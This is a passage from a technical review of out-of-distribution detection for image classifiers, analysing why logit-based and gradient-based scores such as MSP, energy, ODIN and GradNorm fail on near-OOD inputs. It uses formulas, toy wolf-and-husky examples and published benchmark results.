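| Printed circuit | 0.1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.7 |

The wolf has most of the features that raise the husky logit, and its long legs don't lower it. Features in a real network rarely correspond to body parts this neatly, but the logit is calculated the same way.

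Shin and Kim attribute the gap between near-OOD and far-OOD detection to how strongly inputs activate the characteristic feature directions of their predicted class. Near-OOD inputs activate these directions much as ID inputs do, while far-OOD inputs largely fail to. A score based on overall confidence can therefore separate circuits from dogs, but it has little basis for separating wolves from dogs. In *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition*, Lang (2024) calls this the "familiarity trap", in which models confuse new categories with the trained ones they closely resemble, and do so with high confidence.

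Direct measurements support part of this explanation. Oh, Shin and Kim (2026), in *Sparsity as a Key*, trained a sparse autoencoder on the features of an ImageNet ViT-B/16. The autoencoder re-expresses each feature vector as a much longer one with only a few non-zero entries. They defined a class's core features as the 5% of entries with the highest average activation on its training images. Different classes shared almost no core features, apart from close relatives such as breeds of cat. iNaturalist images that the classifier labelled "plant pot" strongly activated that class's core features and hardly activated those of "rosehip".

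Across all classes, images from iNaturalist and OpenImage-O activated the core features of their predicted class clearly more than those of other classes, but less than ID images did. Both sets are far-OOD, so even far-OOD inputs activate these features, though weakly. Some of this alignment is automatic, because the predicted class is by definition the one whose weights best fit the features. The comparison does not test whether near-OOD images come closer to ID levels, but that is a plausible inference given how often classifiers are confident about such images. Near-OOD images cannot all match ID images exactly, because Shin and Kim's own detector catches some of them by their deviations within the same directions.

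Dietterich and Guyer (2022) reached a similar conclusion in *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, which proposed that detectors built on deep classifiers respond to the absence of familiar features rather than the presence of new ones. In the table, the circuit gets a low logit because it lacks ears, coat and mask, but the husky logit does not reflect the features that the wolf has and huskies lack. This single mechanism would explain why detectors succeed on far-OOD inputs and fail on near-OOD ones. The hypothesis also predicts that a detector would readily accept a photograph of a wolf next to a husky, since all the familiar features are there.

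Later papers give different accounts of where the new features get lost. *Don't Miss Out on Novelty* (2023) is about features that the pre-trained network captures poorly, as if the breed classifier had no feature for long legs. Its method adds a measure of what the network leaves unexplained, which reduced the number of missed anomalies. In *COSTARR*, Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025) attribute the loss to the weights. Their "attenuation hypothesis" is that small weights help to tell known classes apart but also suppress information that would reveal an unknown one, as the zero weight on long legs does here. Their detector uses the features both before and after multiplication by the weights, and it performed worse when either set was removed. The two accounts are compatible, but only information lost in the way *COSTARR* describes can be recovered from the existing features.

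### Both errors on real classifiers

ImageNet gives each image one label, but many images show objects from several classes. Li and colleagues used human annotations to find these multi-label images and scored them with five models, from a ResNet-18 to DINOv2 ViT-G/14. The images come from the training distribution, so a good detector should accept them. Logit scores gave them much higher uncertainty than other ID images and separated them from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 60%. For comparison, when Yang and colleagues used all ImageNet test images as the ID data, MSP averaged 79.8% on ImageNet-OOD across 13 convolutional networks.

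The opposite error, a confident prediction for an OOD image, is also common. Li and colleagues measured FPR95 for 14 ImageNet models on ImageNet-OOD, Textures and iNaturalist. MSP averaged 66.5%, and MaxLogit, energy and softmax entropy each averaged over 60%, so all four scores accepted most OOD images on average. These averages include two far-OOD sets. On ImageNet-OOD alone, MSP accepted 83% of the images with a ResNet-18 and 56% with DINOv2 ViT-G/14.

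Two clear cases of confident error involve inputs that are not semantically close to the training classes. Logit scores separated the "striped" class of Textures, normally a far-OOD set, from ImageNet not much better than chance. A likely reason is that ImageNet contains striped classes such as zebra, so a striped pattern alone can activate features that raise the logits for those classes. In the other case, LeNet-5, a small convolutional network trained to tell CIFAR-10 automobiles from trucks, labelled plainly visible dogs as trucks with almost the same confidence as for real trucks.

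These cases fit the shared-activation explanation if "shared" refers to what the network responds to rather than what a person would consider similar. A network that only has to separate cars from trucks may rely on features that some dogs also activate. Shin and Kim also found that on transformers, Textures images deviate little from ID images within the characteristic directions of their predicted class. Confident mistakes are more likely when an input is semantically close to the ID classes, but they can also occur when it is not.

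### What other logit scores recover

MSP discards useful information when it reduces the logits to one number, and several detectors are designed to keep more of it. Another example for comparing these detectors is an image of a husky and a malamute side by side, with high logits for both breeds.

| Score | Wolf (7, 4, 0) | Husky beside malamute (7.2, 7.1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.95 | 0.52 |
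| MaxLogit | 7.0 | 7.2 |
| Energy | 7.05 | 7.84 |
| GEN | −1.96 | −2.20 |
| LogitGap | 5.0 | 3.65 |

Only MaxLogit and energy give the two dogs higher scores than the wolf. Both keep the overall level of the logits, which softmax cancels, so a tie between two high logits does not lower an image's score. The tie even raises the energy score, by up to log 2 (about 0.69) when the two logits are equal and the rest are negligible.

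The same thing happens with real images. In *ImageNet-OOD*, Yang and colleagues found that MaxLogit had an average AUROC of 80.5% on their near-OOD set, 0.7 points above MSP. The ImageNet-OOD images had almost the same ranks under both scores. The improvement came from ID images that the classifier got wrong, which MaxLogit ranked higher. MaxLogit therefore rejects fewer difficult ID images but is no better at detecting OOD ones. Ranking misclassified ID images higher is a disadvantage when the aim is to catch every wrong prediction, and MSP was 2.8 points ahead on that task.

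The level of the logits is more useful for detecting far-OOD inputs than near-OOD ones. In Li and colleagues' results for a ResNet-50, changing from MSP to MaxLogit lowered FPR95 on Textures from 66% to 54%, but raised it on ImageNet-OOD from 77% to 80%. The training loss does not determine this level, because adding the same amount to every logit of an image leaves its cross-entropy unchanged, so any information the level carries about unseen classes is a by-product of training.

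GEN returns to the softmax probabilities but uses more of them than the largest:

$$S_{\text{GEN}} = -\sum_k p_k^{\gamma}\,(1-p_k)^{\gamma}$$

The sum runs over all classes or only the most probable ones, and γ is a small exponent, 0.1 in the table above. With that exponent, a class with a probability of 0.001 contributes 0.50 to the sum, while a class with a probability of 0.5 contributes 0.87. GEN therefore depends on how the remaining probability is spread over unlikely classes, whereas MSP uses only the highest probability. Of the four logit scores that Shin and Kim tested, GEN had the highest near-OOD AUROC on all three main backbones, leading MSP by 2.8 points on the ViT-B/16, 2.2 on the Swin-T and 0.8 on the ResNet-50. Like MSP, though, GEN does not take the overall level of the logits into account.

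LogitGap is a more recent attempt. Liang, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, define it as the average gap between the largest logit and the others. With K classes and the logits sorted from largest to smallest as $z'_1, \dots, z'_K$,

$$S_{\text{LogitGap}} = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j=2}^{K}\,(z'_1 - z'_j)$$

In one study, ID images tended to have a higher top logit and lower remaining logits than OOD images. The study illustrates this with a far-OOD comparison between a 100-class subset of ImageNet and the plants of iNaturalist. It uses CLIP, a model that learned to match images with captions and classifies an image by its similarity to the class names. Because the lowest logits look much the same for ID and OOD images, a refined version of the score averages only over the top N logits. Values of N between 20% and 50% of the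 number of classes worked about equally well.

Liang and colleagues criticise softmax for discarding the absolute size of the logits, but LogitGap discards it too, because adding a constant to every logit leaves the difference $z'_1 - z'_j$ unchanged.

Their theoretical guarantee is also narrower than it sounds. They prove that LogitGap has a false positive rate no higher than that of softmax confidence when the temperature τ, the number that divides the logits before the softmax, exceeds 2(K − 1). For ImageNet-1K this means a temperature above 1,998, whereas ordinary MSP uses 1. At very high temperatures the largest softmax probability is approximately

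$$\max_k p_k \approx \frac{1}{K}\left(1+\frac{K-1}{K}\cdot\frac{S_{\text{LogitGap}}}{\tau}\right)$$

so it ranks images almost exactly as LogitGap does. The guarantee covers the range in which the two scores nearly coincide, and says nothing about the comparison with ordinary MSP.

On ImageNet with CLIP, LogitGap lowered FPR95 from 79.7% to 76.8% on NINCO and from 81.0% to 76.4% on ImageNet-OOD, compared with softmax confidence (MSP). MaxLogit did slightly better than LogitGap on ImageNet-OOD, at 75.9%. For a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on CIFAR-100, FPR95 was 49.2% with LogitGap, 53.1% with MSP, and 66.6% with both MaxLogit and energy. Even with LogitGap, the detector still accepts about half of the near-OOD images in the CIFAR test and about three quarters in the ImageNet tests.

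Each of these scores is a function of the logits, so a better formula can make fuller use of the differences that reach the logits but cannot recover those lost in the final layer's null space. Yang and colleagues, in *CORE*, call any OOD input with confident logits invisible to logit-based detectors. This is fair for scores that measure how strongly one class stands out, but too strong for logits in general, since a detector could check whether the whole pattern of 1,000 logits is typical of huskies, including the values for unrelated classes.

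### The case for keeping logit scores

Researchers have good reasons to keep using logit scores. Label uncertainty differs from OOD uncertainty, but the two are correlated because many images from unseen classes do not fit any known class well. Logit scores also take little compute and avoid the irrelevant feature directions that can dominate a distance score. In Yang and colleagues' comparison on ImageNet-OOD, none of the eight other detectors beat MSP by as much as one point of average AUROC, and Mahalanobis trailed it by 15 points. *RankOOD* (2025) reports similar results for near-OOD tests on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a 200-class subset of ImageNet, where MSP averaged an AUROC of 83.9%, against 84.2% for relative Mahalanobis.

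Li and colleagues, the strongest critics of logit scores cited here, also describe MSP as highly competitive, but they argue that all the competing methods perform poorly on hard cases. How closely other detectors match MSP also depends on the classifier. In Shin and Kim's tests on ImageNet's near-OOD sets, relative Mahalanobis was within a point of MSP on a ResNet-50 but 6.5 points ahead on a ViT-B/16.

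## Why gradient scores share the weakness of logit scores

Gradient scores share much of logit scores' confusion between label uncertainty and OOD uncertainty because the gradient calculation starts from the logits. A gradient measures how quickly one quantity changes as others change. During training, backpropagation computes the gradient of the loss with respect to every weight, and the same calculation can be run on a trained classifier with a new image. Several researchers hoped that unfamiliar images would produce unusual gradients even when their logits look normal.

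This literature uses two kinds of gradient. ODIN uses the gradient with respect to the input, which measures how the classifier's confidence would change if the pixels changed. GradNorm, which Huang, Geng and Li (2021) introduced in *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild*, uses the gradient with respect to the weights. However, *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) uses the name "GradNorm" for a score based on the input gradient.

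### ODIN changes the image before scoring it

Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, designed ODIN to widen the gap in softmax confidence between ID and OOD images. It has four steps:

1. Run the image through the classifier and find the predicted class ŷ.
2. Divide the logits by a temperature T, often 1,000, before the softmax. Compute the gradient of $\log p_{\hat y}$ with respect to every pixel.
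3. Move each pixel by a small amount ε in the direction that raises $p_{\hat y}$.
4. Run the changed image through the classifier and take its largest softmax probability, at the same temperature, as the score.

In symbols,

$$\tilde x = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x \log p_{\hat y}(x;T)\big), \qquad S_{\text{ODIN}} = \max_k p_k(\tilde x;T)$$

For small ε, the third step raises $\log p_{\hat y}$ by about ε times the sum of the absolute pixel gradients. The method therefore helps if ID images have larger pixel gradients than OOD images. Liang, Li and Srikant found that CIFAR-10 images usually had larger gradients than OOD images, even when both had the same softmax score.

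The high temperature turns ODIN into something familiar. At T = 1,000, softmax confidence ranks images almost exactly as LogitGap does. The ODIN paper had in fact already defined the same average gap between logits, under the name $U_1$. As long as the predicted class stays the same, ODIN ranks images approximately by

$$S_{\text{LogitGap}}(x) + \varepsilon\,\lVert\nabla_x S_{\text{LogitGap}}(x)\rVert_1$$

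Suppose images of a husky, a wolf and a printed circuit all have an average gap of 5, and their pixel gradients sum to 800, 750 and 200. With ε = 0.001, their scores become 5.80, 5.75 and 5.20. The circuit's score is now clearly lower, but the wolf's is still close to the husky's. These numbers are invented, but there is reason to expect this pattern because the wolf's ears and coat raise the husky logit through the same features as a husky's, so changes to those pixels should have similar effects.

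ODIN could in principle do better than this because the pixel gradient depends on how the whole backbone responds to the image. Two images with identical logits can therefore have different ODIN scores. Liang, Li and Srikant compared ODIN with MSP on unseen classes, using a DenseNet (a convolutional network) and a random split of CIFAR-100 into 80 classes for training and 20 for testing.

| OOD images | FPR95 with MSP | FPR95 with ODIN |
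|---|---|---|
| The 20 unseen CIFAR-100 classes | 84.1% | 81.1% |
| TinyImageNet, shrunk to CIFAR size | 84.4% | 46.3% |
| TinyImageNet, cropped to CIFAR size | 72.9% | 22.7% |
| Gaussian noise | 98.5% | 1.2% |

MSP failed about equally often on the unseen CIFAR classes and the shrunken TinyImageNet images, but ODIN fixed the problem only on TinyImageNet. On two other networks, ODIN lowered FPR95 on the unseen CIFAR classes by only 2.1 and 4.0 points. Unlike TinyImageNet, the unseen classes come from the same collection as the training images, so the pixel gradients may partly reflect how the images were processed. The researchers also gave ODIN some help by tuning T and ε on 1,000 held-out images from each OOD set, although they report that the choice of tuning set mattered little.

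Some published ODIN results use no gradient. Huang and colleagues found that the perturbation gave no further improvement in their ImageNet tests, so they set ε to zero, which leaves only a logit score at high temperature. *GradPCA* (Seleznova, Chou and colleagues, 2025) reports nearly the same average FPR95 for ODIN (81.98%) and MaxLogit (81.97%) on one ImageNet classifier. With the perturbation, ODIN needs a backward pass and a second forward pass. *Gradient Short-Circuit* (Gu, Qiao and Li, 2025) reports that ODIN takes about three times as long to run as MSP.

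Their own detector changes the features instead of the pixels. It computes the gradient of the predicted class's logit with respect to the features, sets the 5% of features with the largest gradients to zero, and scores the result with energy. The idea is that many OOD images owe their high logit to a few accidental activations. But when the features are the input h of the linear final layer, the gradient is

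$$\nabla_h z_{\hat y} = w_{\hat y}$$

where $w_{\hat y}$ is the predicted class's row of W. It is the same for every image that the classifier calls a husky, so the detector removes the same features from huskies and from wolves. A wolf that has most of a husky's features should lose about as much of its logit as a husky does.

Gu and colleagues report large gains on far-OOD sets but say near-OOD inputs remain a challenge. Their ImageNet comparison needs checking because the ResNet-50 figures for MSP, ODIN, energy and ReAct match those for MobileNetV2, a much smaller network, to two decimals.

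### GradNorm is a feature norm times a measure of confidence

GradNorm doesn't change the image. It asks how strongly the final layer's weights would have to move to make the prediction uniform. Let u be the uniform distribution, which gives each of C classes a probability of 1/C. The loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from u to the softmax output p, a measure of how far apart the two distributions are:

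$$\mathrm{KL}(u\,\Vert\,p) = -\frac{1}{C}\sum_k \log p_k - \log C$$

The rest takes two steps. First, the derivative of this loss with respect to the logit $z_k$ is $p_k - 1/C$. Second, $z_k = \sum_i W_{ki}h_i + b_k$, so changing the weight $W_{ki}$ by a small amount changes $z_k$ by $h_i$ times that amount. Multiplying the two gives

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{KL}}{\partial W_{ki}} = (p_k - 1/C)\,h_i, \qquad \frac{\partial\,\mathrm{KL}}{\partial W} = (p-u)\,h^\top$$

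The gradient is an outer product: every entry is one number from p − u times one number from h. GradNorm adds up the absolute values of all the entries (the L1 norm), and the sum factorises:

$$S_{\text{GradNorm}} = \lVert h\rVert_1\,\lVert p-u\rVert_1$$

So GradNorm needs no backward pass, only the features and the softmax output, which the classifier has already produced. It is therefore a function of h, and the bound on the detection rate of any feature score applies to it too.

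The output term $\lVert p-u\rVert_1$ can't exceed 2(1 − 1/C), which it reaches when one class has all the probability. For 1,000 classes the maximum is 1.998, and many different outputs come close to it.

| Softmax output over 1,000 classes | MSP | Output term |
|---|---|---|
| One class has all the probability | 1.00 | 1.998 |
| 0.99 on one class, the rest spread evenly | 0.99 | 1.978 |
| 0.90 on one class, the rest spread evenly | 0.90 | 1.798 |
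| 0.55 and 0.45 on two classes | 0.55 | 1.996 |
| Equal probability on 10 classes | 0.10 | 1.980 |
| Equal probability on 500 classes | 0.002 | 1.000 |

The output term grows by only 10% as the top probability rises from 0.90 to 0.99, so a 10% difference in the feature norm $\lVert h\rVert_1$ cancels it. A wolf image with a top probability of 0.90 and a feature norm of 440 has a score of 791, the same as a husky image with a top probability of 0.99 and a feature norm of 400.

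The lower rows show an advantage of GradNorm over MSP. The output term stays near its maximum for a blurred husky that might be a malamute, because it falls substantially only when the probability spreads over hundreds of classes. GradNorm would therefore accept many of the ambiguous ID images that MSP rejects. But it would also wrongly accept a wolf whose probability is divided among five breeds of sled dog.

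The L2 norm squares the entries before adding them, so the output term is 1.00 for a fully confident prediction but only 0.71 for the split between husky and malamute. This may partly explain why the L1 norm worked much better than L2 and higher norms in the experiments of Huang and colleagues. Averaged over four OOD sets, FPR95 was 54.7% with the L1 norm and 76.8% with the L2 norm. Fractional norms, with an exponent below 1, came within two points of L1. Huang and colleagues give a more general explanation, that higher norms overweight the largest entries of the gradient.

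In another of their experiments, lowering the softmax temperature to 0.0625 multiplied every logit by 16, which gave almost every image a top probability near 1 and completely saturated the output term. The average FPR95 rose from 54.7% to 70.95%, almost the same as the 71.0% for the feature norm alone, so the output term was no longer contributing anything.

### What the feature norm adds

When the classifier is confident, GradNorm depends mostly on the size of the features. In the earlier example with features for ears, coat, mask and long legs, the features add up to 3 for the husky, 3.4 for the wolf and 0.3 for the circuit. GradNorm easily separates the circuit from the husky, but it scores the wolf higher than the husky because the long legs, which had zero weight in the husky logit, add to the total activation.

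The small classifier with three features and two breeds shows the same effect in the null space, the directions that the final layer discards.

| Input | Features | Feature norm | Energy | GradNorm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Husky | 2, 1, 2 | 5 | 5.05 | 4.53 |
| Wolf that differs in the null space | 4, 3, 0 | 7 | 5.05 | 6.34 |
| Wolf that differs by a constant in all logits | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 2.05 | 0.91 |

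GradNorm distinguishes the husky from the middle wolf, which no logit score can do, but it rates the wolf as more typical of the training data. This happens because its score rises with total activation, whether or not the active features belong to huskies. A feature distance such as KNN would at least measure the same difference as a departure from the training data.

The case for the norm comes from experiments by Huang and colleagues, who tested the two factors separately on a ResNetv2-101 trained on ImageNet. FPR95 was 71.0% for the feature norm, 73.2% for the output term and 54.7% for their product, so the two factors' errors only partly overlapped on the four test sets (iNaturalist, Textures and the scene collections SUN and Places). These sets contain mostly far-OOD images, which tend to activate the learned features weakly.

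### The loss for the predicted label

A different weight gradient comes from the ordinary training loss, with the predicted class ŷ standing in for the unknown label. The derivative of $-\log p_{\hat y}$ with respect to the logits is p minus a vector with 1 at ŷ and 0 elsewhere. The top class contributes 1 − p_max to the sum of absolute values, and the other classes together contribute the same amount again:

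$$\lVert\nabla_W(-\log p_{\hat y})\rVert_1 = \lVert h\rVert_1 \cdot 2\,(1-p_{\max})$$

As confidence rises, this norm goes to zero while GradNorm approaches its maximum. The next table uses a feature norm of 400 and 1,000 classes, with the remaining probability spread evenly across the other classes.

| Top probability | GradNorm | Gradient norm for the predicted label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 719 | 80 |
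| 0.99 | 791 | 8 |
| 0.999 | 798 | 0.8 |

A detector based on this gradient uses its negative as the score, so images classified with high confidence score highest. If the classifier assigns a wolf image a 99.9% probability of being a husky, the gradient is close to zero, as it is for a real husky. The gradients in every earlier layer are also close to zero, because backpropagation passes back a signal that is already that small.

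Detection depends on the order of the scores, not their size, so a detector can still flag inputs with very small gradients. Suppose every wolf has a gradient norm of 0.8. If 95 of 100 dogs have norms below 0.01, a threshold of 0.01 accepts those dogs and flags every wolf. But if 10 of the 100 dogs are ambiguous and have norms near 300, a threshold that accepts 95 dogs must also be near 300. Every wolf then passes, as in the earlier MSP example, and the detection rate is zero.

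The feature norm also pushes this score in the wrong direction. ID images tend to have larger features than far-OOD images, and at equal confidence larger features produce a larger gradient, which this score treats as evidence that an image is OOD. The effect is limited because 1 − p_max varies by factors of ten or a hundred, so the score usually ranks images much as MSP does. Huang and colleagues compared the predicted label with the uniform target. The gradients of ID and OOD images overlapped heavily with the predicted label, and the uniform target lowered FPR95 on SUN by 48 points.

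Papers make opposite predictions about which images should have large gradients. Lee and AlRegib (2020), in *Gradients as a Measure of Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, used labels that fit no single class and argued that unfamiliar inputs require larger changes to the network. *Pixel-wise Gradient Uncertainty for Convolutional Neural Networks applied to Out-of-Distribution Segmentation* (2023) also predicts that a uniform label will give large gradients on OOD data. GradNorm relies on the opposite assumption, that gradients are larger on in-distribution data. With softmax and cross-entropy, the algebra clearly supports GradNorm in one case. When the output is already uniform, p − u is zero, and so is the gradient in every layer. The gradient grows as the prediction becomes more confident, whatever the reason for the confidence.

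Accounts of input gradients conflict in a similar way. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* describes them as often larger for OOD inputs, while Liang, Li and Srikant found them larger for most ID images. Temperature probably explains much of this disagreement. At T = 1, the input gradient of the predicted-label loss shrinks as confidence rises, so familiar images tend to have small gradients. At T = 1,000, the softmax probabilities are nearly equal, so the gradient no longer shrinks in this way.

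### GradNorm's results in 2021 and the 2022 reanalysis

GradNorm looked like a large advance when it appeared. With ResNetv2-101, its average FPR95 was 54.7%, compared with 71.0% for energy, 77.0% for MSP and 81.7% for Mahalanobis. With DenseNet-121, it was 41.0%, compared with 51.3% for energy. Huang and colleagues concluded that gradients carry surprisingly useful information about OOD inputs.

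In the same paper, among five ResNets of increasing size, the average FPR95 was lowest for the second smallest (55.8%) and highest for the largest (66.2%). Huang and colleagues suggested that excess parameters make the gradients of ID and OOD images harder to distinguish. Saturation of the output term would have the same effect if the larger networks were also more confident, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations. These are convolutional networks from before 2021, and on some later transformers GradNorm's ranking reverses.

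In 2022, Igoe, Chung and colleagues asked *How Useful are Gradients for OOD Detection Really?* They started from the factorisation above and pointed out that the output term is twice the total variation distance between the prediction and a uniform distribution. If GradNorm is just a feature norm multiplied by a confidence measure, other confidence measures should work as well. They tried several on the same ResNetv2-101 and the same four OOD sets, with these average AUROCs:

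| Confidence measure | Alone | Multiplied by the feature norm |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 79.2% | 82.1% |
| Distance from uniform | 81.6% | 86.4% (GradNorm) |
| Energy | 82.7% | 87.9% |

Multiplying the feature norm by energy, which requires no gradient, beat GradNorm on each of the four sets. One likely reason is that energy keeps rising with the logits, whereas the distance from uniform levels off near 2. Replacing the L1 feature norm with a fractional one (p = 0.3) raised the AUROC to 91.7%, but Igoe and colleagues acknowledge that they chose that value using the test sets.

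They also invented a gradient score of their own, ExGrad, which averages the gradient norm over all labels, weighted by the predicted probabilities. It factorises too:

$$S_{\text{ExGrad}} = 2\,\lVert h\rVert_1 \sum_k p_k(1-p_k)$$

Across six pairings of three small image sets (MNIST digits, house numbers and CIFAR-10), ExGrad averaged 92.5% and GradNorm 90.6%. The distance from uniform, without the feature norm, did better than both at 93.5%. On ImageNet, ExGrad fell to 69.4%. Part of the problem may be that its two factors offset each other, since ID images tend to have larger features but smaller values of the sum. This can't fully explain the low score, because a version with the sum reversed still reached only 74.8%, which the paper doesn't explain.

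Igoe and colleagues conclude that gradients may contain useful information, but that the existing methods used only information that was easier to obtain in other ways. For GradNorm at the final layer, this follows from algebra alone. The experiments also show that GradNorm's way of combining this information isn't the best available, at least on far-OOD images.

Neither paper tested GradNorm on near-OOD sets for ImageNet. Later comparisons did, and it performed poorly. The figures below, from *RankOOD*, are for a classifier of 200 ImageNet classes, with SSB-hard and NINCO as the near-OOD sets.

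| Detector | Near-OOD FPR95 | Far-OOD FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 54.8% | 35.4% |
| ODIN | 66.8% | 34.2% |
| GradNorm | 82.7% | 66.5% |

These values probably follow the reversed convention of *OpenOOD* version 1.5, so they don't convert to detection rates. ODIN was slightly better than MSP on the far sets and clearly worse on the near ones, which is consistent with its CIFAR-100 experiment. GradNorm was worse than MSP on both, and its FPR95 on NINCO was 83.2%, almost twice MSP's 43.7%.

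*BootOOD* (2025) reports that GradNorm reached an AUROC of 72.8% on the near sets and 84.3% on the far sets of the same 200-class test. Mahalanobis did worse on the near sets, at 61.9%. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) explains that GradNorm works because predictions for ID inputs are more peaked, but predictions for near-OOD inputs are often peaked as well.

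### Gradients from earlier layers

None of this algebra rules out useful information in the gradients of earlier layers. For a fully connected layer l, whose input is the activation vector $a_{l-1}$, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{KL}}{\partial W_l} = \delta_l\,a_{l-1}^\top, \qquad \delta_l = J_l^\top W^\top (p-u)$$

Here $J_l$ describes how small changes in the output of layer l, before its activation function, change the final features h. Two images with identical features have identical final-layer gradients, but they can differ in $a_{l-1}$ and $J_l$. For example, a wolf and a husky might activate different edge or texture detectors in early layers even if the backbone maps both to the same h. The bound for scores computed from h does not apply to a detector that uses such differences.

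The norm of these gradients, however, seems to be a bad way to use them. Huang and colleagues computed GradNorm separately for each part of the ResNetv2-101, with these average FPR95s:

| Weights used for the gradient | FPR95 |
|---|---|
| Block 1 (closest to the input) | 73.5% |
| Block 2 | 74.3% |
| Block 3 | 71.7% |
| Block 4 | 65.1% |
| All layers | 69.4% |
| Final layer only | 54.7% |

*Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification For Pre-trained Neural Network* (2024) builds the same preference into its method, with layer weights that grow exponentially towards the output.

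Igoe and colleagues tested more sharply whether unfamiliar images require new features. A network can fit a single image to a chosen label without learning anything general, so they added one training image from every class to the loss to make the gradient reflect the whole classification task. If unfamiliar images required new features, the full network's gradient should have been more informative than the final layer's. Instead, the AUROC was 78.7% with all layers and 92.5% with the final layer alone. This counts against the hypothesis for digits, house numbers and CIFAR-10 images, which differ from one another far more than a wolf does from a husky.

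A norm also discards direction. The gradients (3, 4) and (7, 0) have the same L1 norm, though they would change the network in different ways. *Low-Dimensional Gradient Helps Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wu, Li et al., 2023) keeps the direction. It takes the gradient of the energy with respect to all weights, projects it onto the main directions of the training images' gradients, and passes the result to existing detectors in place of the features. On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, an ensemble of gradient and feature information had an average FPR95 of 19.6%, 11 points lower than the best earlier detector. The Mahalanobis score on the reduced gradients, however, had an AUROC of 49.3%, about chance.

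GradPCA, a related method, averages the gradients of a chosen output, such as the mean logit, over the training images in each class. Principal component analysis of these class averages gives a subspace, and the score is the proportion of a new image's centred gradient that lies inside it. Seleznova and colleagues argue that gradients have so many dimensions that an OOD input's gradient is unlikely to fall into this subspace by chance. They also retested earlier gradient detectors on two ImageNet classifiers, one of them pretrained on the larger ImageNet-21K.

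| Detector | FPR95, trained on ImageNet-1K only | FPR95, first trained on ImageNet-21K |
|---|---|---|
| Energy (no gradient) | 56.6% | 77.8% |
| Projected gradients of Wu and colleagues | 60.8% | 78.3% |
| GradOrth, another gradient projection | 35.0% | 95.9% |
| GradPCA | 36.6% | 66.2% |

The projected gradients did no better than energy on either classifier, which casts doubt on how widely the 2023 result holds, although the networks differed. GradOrth's scores ranged from the best in the table to no better than chance. GradPCA was steadier, but by default it uses only the weights of the last hidden layer, so its results are weak evidence about gradients from the first layers.

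A more basic objection to the subspace argument is that a near-OOD input's gradient can lie largely inside the subspace. The inner product of two images' gradients measures roughly how much a training step on one image changes the output for the other. Suppose that training on a wolf with the label "husky" would also raise the husky logit for real huskies. The wolf's gradient then points largely in the huskies' direction, inside the subspace, for the same reason that the wolf gets a high husky logit. GradPCA's guarantee doesn't cover this case, because under its assumptions only a gradient sufficiently far outside the subspace proves anything, namely that the input is OOD. The experiments in the table don't settle the question either, since their OOD images again came from iNaturalist, SUN, Places and Textures.

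## How detection falls to zero or below chance

A detector has a detection rate of zero when every OOD input scores at or above the threshold. On some recent networks, GradNorm and several other scores do no better than chance, and in a few published tests the detection rate is exactly zero. AUROC and the detection rate measure different things, so either can fail without the other.

### A tolerable ranking with almost no detection

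Suppose the ID scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Five percent of such scores lie below −1.645, so a threshold of −1.645 accepts 95% of ID inputs. If the OOD scores are also normal, with mean m and standard deviation s, then

$$\text{detection rate} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{-1.645-m}{s}\right), \qquad \text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{-m}{\sqrt{1+s^2}}\right)$$

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x.

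| OOD scores | AUROC | Detection rate | ID inputs flagged when the threshold catches 95% of OOD inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean −0.5, s = 1 | 64% | 12.6% | 87.4% |
| Mean −0.5, s = 0.3 | 68% | 0.007% | 49.7% |
| Mean +0.5, s = 1 | 36% | 1.6% | 98.4% |
| Mean +0.5, s = 2 | 41% | 14.2% | 99.99% |

From the first row to the second, AUROC improves but detection falls almost to zero. The OOD scores in the second row are a little low, but they cluster so tightly that almost none is low enough to be flagged. Wolves would produce such scores if each looked like a dog that was less typical than most huskies but more typical than the oddest 5% of dogs. At a true detection rate of 0.007%, a test on NINCO's 5,879 images would flag 0.4 images on average, and about two in three such tests would flag none.

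AUROC can be as high as 95% with no detection at all, if every OOD score lies just above the threshold. The detection rate can't exceed AUROC/0.95, because each flagged OOD input scores lower than at least 95% of ID inputs. An AUROC of 39% therefore still permits a detection rate of up to 41%. In the fourth row, the ranking is reversed (AUROC below 50%), but detection is better than chance.

The last column is FPR95 as Zhang and colleagues define it, with OOD inputs as the positives. In the second row it is only 49.7%, although the detector misses nearly every OOD input at the usual threshold. In the fourth row it is almost 100%, although the detector catches one OOD input in seven. An FPR95 of 100% under that convention therefore doesn't prove that a detector catches no OOD inputs. A random score has an FPR95 of 95% under both conventions.

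Li and colleagues found a similar gap between ranking and threshold in real scores. The detectors they plotted had different AUROCs on the striped images in Textures, but for every one it was hard to find a threshold that cleanly separated ID from OOD scores.

### Collapses on transformers and on ConvNeXt

Shin and Kim ran the same detectors on several public ImageNet classifiers. The table gives near-OOD AUROC and FPR95 for four detectors that work tolerably well on a ResNet-50. ConvNeXt-B is a newer convolutional network.

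| Detector | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | Swin-T | ConvNeXt-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradNorm | 73.0 / 78.9 | 39.3 / 94.7 | 47.6 / 93.8 | 40.6 / 97.0 |
| ASH | 78.2 / 63.3 | 53.2 / 94.4 | 46.5 / 95.0 | 61.8 / 84.2 |
| DICE | 73.1 / 72.4 | 65.4 / 85.3 | 48.5 / 96.9 | 42.2 / 98.5 |
| Energy | 75.9 / 68.6 | 62.4 / 93.2 | 73.2 / 83.3 | 64.8 / 91.1 |

These FPR95 values probably follow the reversed convention, but those around 95% match what a random score would give. Energy on the ViT-B/16 has a tolerable AUROC but an FPR95 close to chance. MaxLogit shows a sharper contrast on NINCO with the same network, with an AUROC of 72.4% and an FPR95 of 92.9%.

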